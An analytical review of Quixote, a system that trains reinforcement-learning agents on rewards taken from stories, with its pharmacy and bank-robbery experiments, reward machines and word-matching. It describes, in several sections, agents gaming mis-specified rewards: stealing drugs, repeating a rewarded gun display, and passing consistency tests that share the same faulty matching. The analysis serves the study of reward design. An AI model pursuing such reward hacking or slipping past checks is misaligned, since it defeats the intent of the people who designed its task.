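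*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the best policy. In its example, the agent can enter one of two final states. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent chooses the first state, which has no real reward.

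His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in, so the agent has to give back any potential it has built up. Klassen explains that the original theorem avoided the problem for undiscounted tasks by assuming a single final state that every policy eventually reaches. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the more general condition that the term at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero at every final state is the standard way to ensure this.

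### Why Quixote has to break the rule

Quixote's event rewards have the form that the theorem requires, up to the last step, though the 2016 papers do not present them this way. The reward rule is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for every action plus a bonus of 10w + 1 whenever an action advances the plot. Let the potential Φ(u) be the sum of the bonuses on the path from the root to node u. With γ at 1, the bonus for moving to a child equals the difference between the two nodes' potentials, and staying at a node gives a difference of zero.

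This potential depends on both the state of the town and what the agent has done. The theorem still applies, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends its guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states. Bahrpeyma similarly treats a potential over the current step of a plan as an ordinary fixed potential over a larger state.

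If Quixote also set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, as the theorem requires, the agent would steal. Without the bonuses, every action gives a reward of −1 until the agent gets home with a drug, so the best route is the quickest one, which is theft. Bonuses that meet the theorem's condition cannot change which route is best.

The example at the counter confirms this. Let c be the agent's potential when it reaches the counter. Buying takes three actions, for a reward of −3. The purchase raises the potential by 11, and arriving home drops it from c + 11 to zero. The total is −3 + 11 − (c + 11), or −3 − c. Stealing takes two actions, for a reward of −2, and arriving home drops the potential from c to zero, so the total is −2 − c. Stealing therefore scores 1 higher than buying, the same margin as without any story.

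Quixote instead lets the agent keep the reward it has earned. The buyer finishes with a potential of c + 22 and the thief with c, which gives the totals of 19 and −2 in the table. If a designer tried to fix Quixote by adding the missing condition, the agent would learn to rob the pharmacy, perhaps faster than before.

Other researchers have also dropped the condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves potentials in place at final states for a stronger effect on learning speed, even though this may change the best policy. Quixote's reward is intended to change the best policy.

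Viewing the reward in terms of potentials shows that Quixote's agent still cannot gain by going round in circles, so it avoids the bicycle's failure. However, it has no protection against badly chosen numbers, because the best ending is now whichever one has the highest potential after the step penalties are subtracted. This also favours longer plots, since longer paths tend to lead to leaves with higher potentials.

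One could remove that pull by giving every leaf the same potential and dividing it among the events leading to it. All complete plots would then earn the same bonus, and the agent would choose the one with the fewest steps. An agent that stole would still miss part of the bonus, so theft would stay unattractive if the total were large enough. However, an event's reward would depend on the length of its plot as well as on its importance.

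None of this carries over neatly to Robbery World, where γ is 0.9. For the theorem's formula to hold, an agent waiting at a node with a potential of 20 would have to receive a reward of 0.9 × 20 − 20, or −2, at every step. Quixote doesn't apply this penalty, so its rewards there are not differences of a potential even before the episode ends.

### How fast the tree grows

Harrison and colleagues note that the learning problem grows linearly with the number of nodes in the tree. They accept the longer training because it happens in advance and Quixote needs it only once per environment. But the number of nodes can grow far faster than the number of events.

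Suppose that a plot contains n events and the graph allows them in any order. There are n choices for the first event, n − 1 for the second and so on, which gives n! plots. The tree has one node for each possible beginning of a plot. The number of beginnings with k events is n! / (n − k)!, so the total is

nodes = Σ n! / (n − k)!, summed from k = 0 to n

For five events, this is 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326. The last two terms are equal because only one event remains after the fourth. For larger n, the total is very close to 2.718 times the number of plots.

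| Events in free order | Plots | Tree nodes | Sets of completed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 326 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 109,601 | 256 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,864,101 | 1,024 |

The agent has to learn about every combination of a town state and a tree node. If the town had 100 states, eight events that could happen in any order would produce about 11 million combinations. Real plot graphs have ordering rules and exclusions, which greatly reduce the number of nodes. The hand-drawn pharmacy graph has 13 events, but its tree has only 827 nodes. The robbery stories were harder to handle, with about 350,000 plots before Quixote removed the events that matched no action.

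The last column of the table shows how many states the agent would need if it tracked only which events it had completed, not their order. Each event is either done or not, so n events give 2ⁿ possibilities.

This smaller memory is enough for a plot graph. An event may come next if every event that must precede it has happened and no event that excludes it has happened. Neither this rule nor the reward for an event depends on the order of the earlier events. Two nodes that contain the same events in different orders therefore have identical branches and rewards below them, and the agent loses nothing if the software merges them. This holds when the tree contains every plot the graph allows. In a tree built from a selection of plots, two such nodes may have different continuations.

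Ng and colleagues had already used a memory of this kind in 1999. In their experiment, as Klassen describes it, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The researchers enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had collected. The number of flags is enough to determine this because the order is fixed.

The tree has an advantage if the designer wants rewards to depend on order, for instance to make an agent finish one part of the errand before it starts another. The tree records the full order of events, but Quixote's rule doesn't use most of it.

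### Reward machines

In 2018, two years after Quixote, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine, a more compact way to store an agent's progress. It is a small automaton, meaning a set of states with rules for moving between them. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) define it by its states, including a starting state; a list of propositions that can be true in the environment; a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the true propositions; and a reward for each move between states. It can also have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, either of which ends the episode. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true at each moment.

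The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment's state and the reward machine's state. Rewards that depend on history then depend only on this pair, so the problem is Markovian again. Adding the tree node to the agent's state works the same way, because a trajectory tree is in effect a reward machine that never merges two states, with event matching as its labelling function.

A designer can merge two states of the machine whenever the rest of the task is the same. For the three invented plots, six states are enough:

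- nothing done yet
- prescription only
- money only
- prescription and money
- drug bought
- home with the drug

The tree needs 11 nodes for the same plots, and a memory of completed events needs eight. The machine needs two fewer than that because which drug the agent bought no longer matters once it only has to go home. But if eight events can occur in any order and each earns its reward once, the machine still needs 256 states to track which ones are left.

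A rejecting state could also explicitly forbid theft, which Quixote's tree can't do. A designer could add a rule that sends the machine to that state if the agent picks up a drug without having paid, and the errand would then end in failure. But someone has to think of theft and define a proposition for it. A machine built only from people's accounts of buying medicine would lack the rule for the same reason that the plot graph does.

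### Machines written by language models

Experts used to design reward machines by hand for each task. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to write them from plain-language descriptions. This replaces much of what Scheherazade did by clustering and counting, and it doesn't require a collection of stories.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, gave GPT-4o a written task and a picture of the environment. It produced a reward machine, the code for the machine's labelling function, and a short description of each state. A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could optionally check the result. In one test, an agent in a Minecraft-like world had to mine a diamond after first collecting wood, stone and iron. The environment rewarded only the diamond. An agent trained on that reward alone made very little progress, while one that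 also earned rewards from the machine consistently completed the whole sequence. On three difficult puzzles with keys and locked doors, the agent with the machine reached nearly the full reward, while the comparison methods learned nothing.

These results are averages over three training runs. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also asked open models of various sizes to write machines for 1,000 small tasks, and the larger ones wrote correct machines more often. Another language model graded the machines, so the exact scores may not be fully reliable.

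Parac and Ardon measured accuracy more directly, by comparing the machines with ones that experts had written. In 120 attempts at 12 tasks, the model's machine was equivalent to the expert's 114 times and malformed the other six. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent.

One of their tasks closely resembles a small plot graph. An agent on a grid has to visit six objects, two of each colour, taking the red ones before the blue ones and the blue ones before the green. A machine for this task needs 10 states, while a trajectory tree needs 29 nodes. The agent with the machine succeeded in 98% of attempts. The methods without one almost never did, although their policies had a form of memory built into the network. The agents in these tests trained with the experts' machines, so the success rates show how much a correct machine helps. How often a language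 model writes a correct machine was measured separately, in the comparison of 120 attempts, and no single experiment in the paper tests both.

The machines also depend on correct labels. In the main experiments, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, decided which propositions were true. When Parac and Ardon reversed 2% of the labels on the grid, an agent that treated every label as correct succeeded in 55% of attempts at the six-object task, while one that kept a probability for each state of the machine succeeded in 79%. Quixote has no such safeguard, and once an action counts as an event, the agent moves down the tree and cannot go back.

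Both projects differ from Quixote in purpose. Creus Castanyer and colleagues want the agent to reach a given goal sooner, and they state that a well-designed machine preserves the best policy of the original task. Their tasks involve keys, doors and diamonds. When Parac and Ardon include a prohibition, such as avoiding all triangles, they state it in the task description. Neither paper tests an errand on which the quickest route breaks an unstated norm. A language model asked to write a machine for fetching medicine would probably include payment, since its training data contains many accounts of people buying things. But the norm would then come from that training, and the designer would no longer have a set of stories to check it against.

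## Training the pharmacy agent and checking its behaviour

Harrison and Riedl first tried their reward rule in Pharmacy World, where they trained an agent and compared its route with the stories. Harrison and colleagues report the same experiment and the user study in the IJCAI paper.

### The town

The errand in Pharmacy World starts and ends at the house, one of five places in the town. Either drug completes the errand, but the researchers consider the strong drug the better result. Getting it requires a prescription as well as money.

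The examination for a prescription fails 25% of the time and is the only random event in the town. The agent can steal money from the bank and drugs from the pharmacy, and each theft lets it skip the action of asking first. Neither paper mentions an alarm, an arrest or a pharmacist who objects. Theft therefore seems to have no consequences inside the simulation, so anything that discourages it has to come from the stories.

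Harrison and Riedl included the weak drug because both examinations can fail, and an agent with no prescription could then finish the errand only by stealing. The weak drug guarantees an honest way to finish, so the agent never has to choose between stealing and coming home with nothing, which is the choice one would most like to see tested.

### Stories written for the test

No member of the public told a story for this experiment. Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph themselves, with these 13 plot events:

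- leaving the house and going home
- going to the bank, to the clinic (which the graph calls the hospital), to the doctor and to the pharmacy
- withdrawing money
- getting a prescription at the clinic, and failing to get one there
- getting a prescription at the doctor's office, and failing to get one there
- buying the strong drug, and buying the weak drug

The graph allows 213 plots, which make up a trajectory tree of 827 nodes. The IJCAI paper describes the 213 stories as "manually authored", but the earlier paper explains that the graph generated them. Since the numbers match, the two papers almost certainly refer to the same set, and the researchers wrote the graph by hand rather than the stories.

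They also did the event matching by hand. The reward for the four prescription events depends on how the examination turns out.

Harrison and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. Li and his co-authors had already evaluated the step from stories to plot graphs, and a handmade set of stories made it easier to control the test of the new parts. This is sensible for a first experiment, but it cannot show how the method handles wrongly grouped sentences, accidental exclusions or missing rules about order, because none of these can occur here. The people who drew the graph also knew the town, unlike ordinary storytellers, so every plot event had a match in the simulation.

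The experiment therefore tests only the reward stage, by checking whether an agent follows a correct plot graph when every event is correctly matched to an action. The designers chose which steps to reward, which is close to the manual reward shaping that stories were supposed to replace.

### Two hundred thousand errands

The agent trained for 200,000 episodes, each a single attempt at the errand. At first it chose a random action 80% of the time, and the researchers slowly lowered that share so that it relied more on what it had learned. They set α to 0.5, so each correction moved an estimate halfway towards the newly calculated value.

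Harrison and colleagues report that 200,000 episodes were enough for the estimates to settle. This gave the agent plenty of practice even with the rarest case, in which both examinations fail. If the two examinations are independent, this happens one time in 16, so an agent that always tried the second place after failing at the first would meet it about 12,500 times.

The researchers then examined the trained policy. What the agent does depends on the examinations:

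| Examinations | Chance | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The first succeeds | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy (strong drug), home |
| Only the second succeeds | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (strong drug), home |
| Both fail | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (weak drug), home |

The agent pays in all three cases. It also asks the teller for the money and the pharmacist for the drug, although neither request earns a reward. The stories don't mention these steps, but the agent found them because it couldn't get to the rewarded events without them. Reinforcement learning thus filled gaps in the stories, as Harrison and Riedl wanted.

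After a failed examination, the agent correctly moves on to the doctor's office, but it also earns a reward for the failure, because the graph treats a failed examination as a plot event like any other. The errand with a successful first examination completes eight plot events, and each of the other two completes ten. Depending on the weights, an errand with a failed examination can therefore earn a higher total reward than one without. This does no harm in Pharmacy World, because the agent can't make an examination fail. In a simulation where it could, the same graph might reward it for doing so.

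The reward rule doesn't mark the strong drug as better, either. The agent's choice of the strong drug must come from the event weights or the shape of the tree, and neither paper explains this.

### Staying inside the story space

Harrison and Riedl consider training successful if the policy is consistent, meaning that the plot events the agent completes form one of the plots it trained on. All three routes meet this criterion.

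An agent could fail the test if the rewards were too small to outweigh the extra steps, or if it had too little practice to find the honest route, so a pass shows that Q-learning found the behaviour that the rewards favoured. But the test can't reveal a fault in the plot graph, because the same tree supplied both the rewards and the test. If the graph had contained a robbery, an agent that committed it would also have passed. The researchers had also chosen the base value to suit this town, which makes the success less surprising.

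The test also can't detect some misbehaviour, because it covers only plot events. For example, an agent could buy the strong drug and steal the weak one on its way out. Picking up a drug is not a plot event, so the completed events would still form a legal plot and the policy would count as consistent. The step penalty discourages this particular theft, and in a town this small, anyone reading the policy would notice it. In a larger simulation, where nobody could read the whole policy, the test alone would not detect the theft.

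The opposite error is possible as well. An agent that borrowed the money from a neighbour would fail, because no plot includes a neighbour.

### The missing queue

In Georgia Tech's press release, the robot earns its reward for "waiting patiently in line" as well as for paying, and newspapers repeated the detail about waiting. In the *Guardian*'s report, the robot either robs the chemist or chooses to "be polite and wait in line". The opening of that report appears in the blog post *Machines, ethics, and "value-aligned reward signals"* (2016).

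The plot graph in *Towards Learning From Stories* has no event for waiting in line. None of its 13 events involves another customer, nor does any action the two papers describe, so the agent has nobody to queue behind.

The World Economic Forum (2016) described the actual experiment more accurately. In its account, researchers told a robot to fetch drugs from a pharmacy, and the robot learned that it was acceptable to take the time to go to the bank and withdraw money. This matches Pharmacy World and suggests that the ethics workshop paper, which the press release announced, relied on the same experiment. A press account isn't enough to establish whether the two papers used exactly the same graph, so the absence of a queue is certain only for the graph in *Towards Learning From Stories*.

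The difference matters because the experiment supports only half of Georgia Tech's promise. The agent learned to pay, but the town had no line of customers to wait in. If someone added a line and left the plot graph unchanged, the agent would lose 1 point of reward for every turn it waited. If the simulation let it push to the front, it would do that and then pay for the drug, because paying earns a reward and waiting does not. Stories in which people mention the line might well fix this, but nobody has shown that in Pharmacy World.

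### What the viewers saw

For the user study, Harrison and colleagues built a graphical version of the town and showed people replays of three agents. These included the Quixote agent and a baseline agent, which trained for the same number of episodes but earned a reward only for bringing home either drug.

The third agent, called the human agent, did no learning. Three people unfamiliar with the research each played through the errand three times, once for every possible outcome of the examinations, in random order. The researchers then programmed the agent to do whatever most of the three did. Three players are very few to represent human behaviour in general, though the errand leaves limited room for variety.

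Each viewer watched two replays of the same case, one of them always from the Quixote agent, and chose which agent acted more like a human or answered that both were equally humanlike. They then did the same for the other two cases. The order of the replays and of the cases was random. Over several weeks, 83 people took part online and made 199 comparisons, about a fifth fewer than the 249 expected if everyone had judged all three cases.

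Harrison and colleagues expected the Quixote agent to beat the baseline and to do about as well as the human agent, though they cared more about beating the baseline.

| Compared with | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline agent | Only second succeeds | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline agent | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
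| Human agent | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human agent | Only second succeeds | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human agent | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Over the three cases, the Quixote agent beat the baseline by 74 to 20, with 14 ties. It lost to the human agent by 42 to 14, with 35 ties.

The researchers tested each row against an even split among the three answers, and each differed significantly at the 5% level. The result was borderline for the 25 comparisons with the human agent in which only the second examination succeeds, where the published counts give a p-value of about 0.048. Excluding ties, a split at least as lopsided as 3 to 13 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the human agent's lead there is probably real.

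The first comparison with the human agent also serves as a check on the viewers. Harrison and colleagues note that the two agents act identically when the first examination succeeds, but 12 of the 33 viewers called one of them more humanlike. Nine of those 12 chose the human agent, a split that guessing could produce. These 12 viewers reported a difference where there was none, so some of the answers in the other rows must also be guesses.

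The win over the baseline is large enough to hold despite that much noise. It is harder to interpret, because the IJCAI paper doesn't describe what the baseline agent did in its replays. That agent apparently earns the same reward for stealing as for buying, however much it wanders on the way. The viewers may have watched it steal, or take a strange route to a lawful purchase.

Only 2 of 32 viewers found the baseline agent more humanlike than the Quixote agent when the first examination succeeded, but 18 of 76 did when at least one examination failed. If the baseline went straight to the pharmacy and stole the drug, it would never visit a doctor and would look the same in every case. The difference would then mean that the Quixote agent looked stranger to people after a failed examination. The numbers are small and the baseline's route is a guess, but the comparison with the human agent also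 suggests this explanation.

### Errands one at a time

After a failed examination, the human agent keeps trying to get a prescription before it does anything else. The Quixote agent goes from the clinic to the bank, withdraws the money, and only then tries the doctor's office. Harrison and colleagues think this is why viewers preferred the human agent. People finish one task before they start the next, while the Quixote agent interleaves tasks when that is more efficient. The researchers call the human habit conceptual locality, or thought flow, and cite a 2005 paper on interactive fiction by Nelson and Mateas for the idea.

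The reward rule explains the interleaving. Whether the agent visits the bank before or after the doctor's office, it completes the same ten plot events and earns the same event rewards. The orders differ only in how many other actions they require, each of which carries a penalty of 1, so the agent takes whichever order needs fewer steps in this town. The stories kept the agent from stealing at the pharmacy counter to save steps, but it still chooses the most efficient option wherever the plot graph leaves a choice.

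Harrison and colleagues offer this explanation of the votes as a hypothesis, and it is plausible but untested. It fits the fact that the human agent took the lead only where the routes differed. But the agents interleave tasks only after a failed examination, so the study can't show whether people disliked the interleaving or were reacting to how the agent handled a setback. Someone who watches an agent fail at the clinic and walk off to the bank may conclude that it has given up or forgotten what it came for. A replay in which the agent switches between tasks without a failure would help distinguish these explanations.

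Harrison and colleagues suggest adding a general preference for finishing a task before moving on, but leave this to future work. The order could also be learned from the stories. However, learned plot graphs often lack such rules, as Li's tests showed, and the graph the researchers drew themselves also left this order open. Stories from the public would supply it only if enough people described a failed examination followed by a second attempt, which they will seldom do when asked about an ordinary trip to the pharmacy.

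Riedl said in a comment to the press, reproduced in the forum thread *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, that Quixote can learn to perform a task "the same way humans tend to do it". The user study supports this for errands that went smoothly, where the agent did exactly what the human players did. In the other quarter of errands, the agent behaved honestly but slightly oddly.

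### Humanlike is not the same as right

The only question viewers answered was which agent acted more like a human. That question suits Harrison and colleagues' goal of training believable agents, but it is a much weaker test of whether an agent behaves acceptably. People do steal, so a viewer could find a theft both humanlike and wrong.

The votes themselves show how little the question has to do with honesty. Harrison and colleagues mention no theft by the human agent, and the main difference they report between it and the Quixote agent is the order of the errands. Yet where an examination failed, viewers who had a preference chose the human agent by 33 to 11. If the order of two lawful errands can produce a margin like that, then so could an aimless route, and the 74 votes against the baseline need not have been votes against stealing. (Whether an agent that merely avoids theft has learned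 anything about values is a further question, which no count of this kind could answer.)

A study of acceptable behaviour would need to ask viewers a different question, such as which agent they would trust to run an errand. It would also need replays in which acceptable and humanlike behaviour don't occur together. For example, one agent could walk briskly to the pharmacy and steal the drug, as a human thief would, while another paid for everything but wandered around the town like a machine.

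## Matching story events to the agent's actions

For the pharmacy agent that paid for the drug, Harrison and Riedl had matched every plot event to the simulation by hand, and they had drawn up those events with the simulated town in mind. Ordinary storytellers don't know what the agent can do. One may write that John was convicted of robbery, although the simulated robbery ends before any trial. Another may write that he went to the bank, which could match either the agent's action for going inside the bank or its action for going outside.

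Q-learning can fill in actions that no storyteller mentions, such as asking the pharmacist for the drug. But when a plot event matches no action or several, the software has to decide how to handle the event before training starts. Quixote does this event matching by comparing words.

### Comparing sentences with action labels

Every action has a short label in plain English. In Pharmacy World, the researchers wrote the labels by hand. Quixote compares each label with the sentences that make up each plot event, using word2vec, a program from 2013 that turns a word into a list of numbers called a vector. Word2vec learns the vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions.

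Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence. Quixote does the same for the action label, then measures the angle between the two:

cos(e, A) = (e · A) / (|e| × |A|)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. A plot event E is a cluster of n sentences, so Harrison and colleagues take the average:

sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A), summed over the sentences e in E

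If the similarity between an event and an action is above a threshold, the action counts as carrying out the event. One event can match several actions, and vice versa. Quixote then deletes every event without a match from all the plots and builds the trajectory tree from what remains.

In an invented example of this measure, every word vector has length 1, unrelated words have a cosine of 0, and "buy" and "purchase" have a cosine of 0.7, as do "arrived" and "arrive". The example omits small words such as "the".

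| Sentence in a story | Action label | Same act? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy strong drugs | Purchase strong drugs | Yes | 0.90 |
| Buy strong drugs | Pick up strong drugs | No | 0.58 |
| Police arrived | Police arrive outside bank | Yes | 0.60 |
| John sees Sally | John shows Sally gun | No | 0.58 |
| Sally gives John money | John gives Sally money | No | 1.00 |

Most of the similarity comes from the people and objects that the two phrases share, and the verb, which describes the action, is only one word among several. Seeing Sally and showing her a gun therefore score almost as high as the arrival of the police and its own label. The last pair scores 1 because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so no threshold would separate two acts that differ only in who gives the money to whom. With real vectors, unrelated words often have a small positive cosine, which would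 push some of the wrong matches above 0.6.

### When an event has no match

Harrison and colleagues tested the effect of failing to match a story event to an action in Pharmacy World. They removed single events from the trajectory tree and trained a new agent on the rest with the same settings. Every policy stayed acceptable except when the missing event was "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs", in which case the agent stole.

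If "buy strong drugs" is removed from the tree, "go home" comes directly after "go to pharmacy". Under the reward rule, the agent then earns the reward for arriving home whether or not it has paid.

| Action | Buying | Stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Request the drug | −1 | not needed |
| Buy it or pick it up | −1 | −1 |
| Go home | +10 | +10 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

In the same comparison with the purchase still in the tree, buying scores 19 and stealing scores −2. Without the purchase, stealing scores 1 point higher than buying, which is the penalty for the request.

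Raising the base value b doesn't change this result. Buying earns b − 2 and stealing earns b − 1, so stealing always earns 1 more. Harrison and colleagues conclude that missing and ambiguous matches both require precise tuning of the reward. But when a match is missing, the event that needs a larger reward is no longer there, so the designer has to notice that it is missing and put it back.

Most of the other events can safely go unrewarded because the town's rules require them. An agent that earns nothing for going to the bank still has to go there to withdraw money. It also cannot buy the strong drug without a prescription, or get a prescription without an examination. According to Harrison and colleagues, the danger arises when the agent can complete a task in several ways but only one is rewarded. If that reward disappears, the agent goes back to the fastest way.

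By the same reasoning, an agent trained without "withdraw money" should take the cash from the bank and then pay the pharmacist with it, since the purchase still earns a reward. Losing only one of the two purchases leads to theft, which is a little surprising because the agent could earn a reward by buying the other drug. Presumably the tree didn't offer that choice everywhere. For instance, once the agent had its prescription, every plot may have continued with the strong drug.

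Errors on just three of the 13 events matter because these three include the steps that the agent was supposed to learn from the stories. There is no particular reason to expect a matcher to be more accurate on them than on the other events. If it finds each event with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will find all three only 73% of the time.

### When picking up counts as buying

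To study the opposite mistake, matching an event to too many actions, Harrison and colleagues used word2vec to match the events and tried several similarity thresholds. Many of the extra matches did no harm, either because the agent could never choose between the matched actions in the same place or because all of them were acceptable. For example, "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it, but the agent can never do both from the same place.

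"Buy strong drugs," by contrast, matched both purchasing the drug and picking it up, which is theft if the agent hasn't asked first. The agent could therefore steal the drug and be rewarded for buying it. It did so unless the reward for the proper purchase was high enough to make up for the extra step.

How much higher the reward has to be follows from a short calculation. Suppose both actions earn the full reward b for the event. Buying then gives b − 1 after the request, and picking up gives b, so theft again leads by 1 at every base value. The two actions need different rewards, and Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each by the confidence of the match. Let s₁ be the similarity between the event and "purchase", and s₂ the similarity between the event and "pick up". With an event importance of 1, and the same trip home afterwards, the totals for this part of the errand are:

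buying = −1 + b × s₁

stealing = b × s₂

Buying wins only if

s₁ − s₂ > 1/b

With a base value of 10, the proper action's similarity has to exceed the other action's by more than 0.1. With a base value of 2, which the researchers used for the bank robbery, the difference has to be more than 0.5. In the invented example above, the similarities are 0.90 for buying the drug and 0.58 for stealing it, a difference of 0.32. The agent would therefore buy the drug at base 10, where buying scores 8 and stealing scores 5.8, but steal it at base 2, where buying scores 0.8 and stealing scores 1.16.

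At base 2, the condition can be impossible to meet. A cosine is never above 1, so two actions that both pass a threshold of 0.6 differ in similarity by at most 0.4, and an honest action that takes one step longer would always lose to a dishonest one. For the honest action to win, the base value would have to be above 2.5, and much higher if the two similarities are close. A lead of 0.02 would require a base value above 50. If the honest route needs k extra steps, the required lead grows to k/b.

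Raising the threshold until "pick up" no longer matches would also work, but the same threshold applies to every event in the plot graph, so a higher one may exclude correct matches for other events. If it excludes the match for "withdraw money", the agent robs the bank, as in the removal test. Theft can therefore result from a threshold that is too low or too high.

### Robbery World

In these tests the researchers still wrote the plot events themselves, but in Robbery World, Harrison and colleagues ran the full procedure, starting with sentences written by strangers and ending with a trained agent.

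The robber is called John and the teller Sally. John starts outside the bank and Sally inside, and the police are absent until they arrive outside. The objects are a cash register, a bag, a note, a gun, a revolver and the money. Characters can move in and out of the bank, give or take objects, pull out a weapon, show it to someone or shoot. Sally can also press the alarm and call the police, and the police can arrest people. There are 97 actions in total, and only one can happen at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, in his hands or in the bag, or when he is arrested or killed.

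A single policy chooses the actions of all the characters. The agent here is therefore closer to a director than to a robber. (What successful training of this kind implies about values comes later.)

The researchers first trained two policies without stories. One earned a reward for reaching any ending, and its best strategy was to have the police arrive and arrest John before he had taken anything. The other earned a reward only if John left with the money. It had him enter the bank, open the register, take the money and walk out without interacting with Sally or the police. Neither sequence matches any of the plots, because the first skips the events that lead up to the arrest, and John interacts with Sally or the police in every story.

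Li and colleagues had collected the 60 stories for their 2013 paper. In a typical story, John shows Sally his gun and demands money, Sally calls the police, and John is arrested and convicted. Cleaning the collection produced about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of events. Quixote then matched events to the agent's actions and deleted the events that had no match. Each policy trained for 500,000 episodes.

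Harrison and colleagues compared a perfect match, made by hand, with three thresholds:

| Matching | Plots | Tree nodes | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | not given | not given | A robbery involving John, Sally and the police |
| Threshold 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| Threshold 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as with matching by hand |
| Threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally his gun repeatedly |

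At 0.8, the software matched none of the police's actions to the events that mention the police, so all those events disappeared and the police took no part. Under the simulation's rules, the story could then end only with John's escape or death.

The result at 0.7 is the best evidence for the method. The software missed two events, Sally taking money from the register and the police arriving, but both still happened. As in the pharmacy, the agent learned these actions as steps towards later rewards, because Sally has to take the money out before she can hand it over and the police have to arrive before they can arrest anyone.

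Deleting unmatched events shrank the trees from 350,000 plots to a few thousand or fewer, so Harrison and colleagues suggest that the method may scale better than the cleaned stories would indicate, though they note that this isn't proof. Part of the reduction is legitimate, since an event like a conviction has no place in this simulation. But the tree at 0.8 is small partly because it no longer includes the police. Without the number of plots under perfect matching, it is hard to say how much of the reduction comes from removing events the agent could never perform and how much from matching mistakes.

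The experiment also doesn't show how to choose the threshold in advance. To recognise 0.7 as the best of the three, a designer would have to watch the results or compare them with a match made by hand, and making that match would remove the need for the software.

### Why the robber with the gun passes the test

All four policies trained on stories passed the consistency test, including the policy at 0.6, although Harrison and colleagues say most people would probably find that policy unnatural.

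No action in Robbery World corresponds to seeing someone, so events such as "John sees Sally" should have been deleted. At the 0.6 threshold, this event still matched an action, and many events matched John showing Sally the gun. Whenever one of them is next in the tree, the agent has John show the gun, moves down to the next node and receives the reward. If the following event has the same false match, John shows the gun again.

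The tree was meant to stop the agent from repeating a rewarded action. It still prevents an endless loop, but not this shorter repetition, because each showing of the gun counts as a different event. The low base value of 2 also encourages the repetition. A match at 0.6 or above earns at least 1.2 at once, while an event that first needs one unrewarded step earns at most 2 − 1 = 1 before discounting. Where the tree offers both, the agent gains more in the short term by showing the gun.

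The consistency test is then applied to the list of completed events, according to which John has entered the bank, seen Sally, approached her and so on. The test uses the same matches between actions and events that determined the rewards, so a false match causes the same error in both.

A missing match weakens the test in another way, because Quixote deletes the unmatched event from the plots and no policy can then fail for leaving it out. The robbery without police passes at 0.8 because the plots used for training at that threshold have no police. By the same definition, an agent that steals the drug would pass in the removal test. If "buy strong drugs" is missing from the tree, an agent that goes to the pharmacy, picks up the drug and goes home has completed a plot. Harrison and colleagues counted such policies as failures in Pharmacy World, so they must have judged them by something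 other than the reduced tree.

So the test becomes easier to pass as matching gets worse, whether the software finds too many matches or too few. The less accurate the matches, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the behaviour resembles the stories. Harrison and colleagues treat the four passes as a sign that the stories influence learning, which is fair because the two policies trained without stories failed. However, they assumed perfect matching when judging at least the first of those failures, which is a stricter standard than the policies at 0.6 and 0.8 had to meet.

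The researchers could have applied the stricter standard throughout, because they already had a hand-made match between events and actions for this world. Applying it to the agent's actions at 0.6 would have removed "John sees Sally" and counted showing the gun at most once for each event that actually involves showing it. A panel of viewers, as in the pharmacy study, would also have noticed the repetition.

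### What language models have changed

Similarity scores remained popular after 2016, and the vectors improved. By the early 2020s, researchers were using vision-language models to turn a video of an agent and a written instruction into vectors in the same space, and rewarding the agent when the two were close. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice in three games and found mistakes much like Quixote's. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors can be close even though the results are very different. The scores also stayed high when the researchers reversed a video, negated the instruction or put two steps in the wrong order.

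The agents exploited this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task was to fetch a key and leave the room. They earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. Agents trained on the two similarity rewards scored 49% and 41% below an agent rewarded simply for exploring. Huang and colleagues improved the results by giving each reward only once, above a strict threshold, and by reducing rewards that came too often. Quixote's tree already enforces order and rewards each event only once, so it avoids some of these problems, but it has no protection against the problem of the red and blue pills.

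Newer systems have largely stopped measuring how similar two phrases are. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use a short program, written by a language model, to check whether an event has happened. For "buy the drug", the program could check that the agent has the drug and the pharmacist has the money. Just picking up the drug would fail this check, however similar the two phrases are. But the program needs access to the simulation's internal data, which a robot in a real pharmacy doesn't have.

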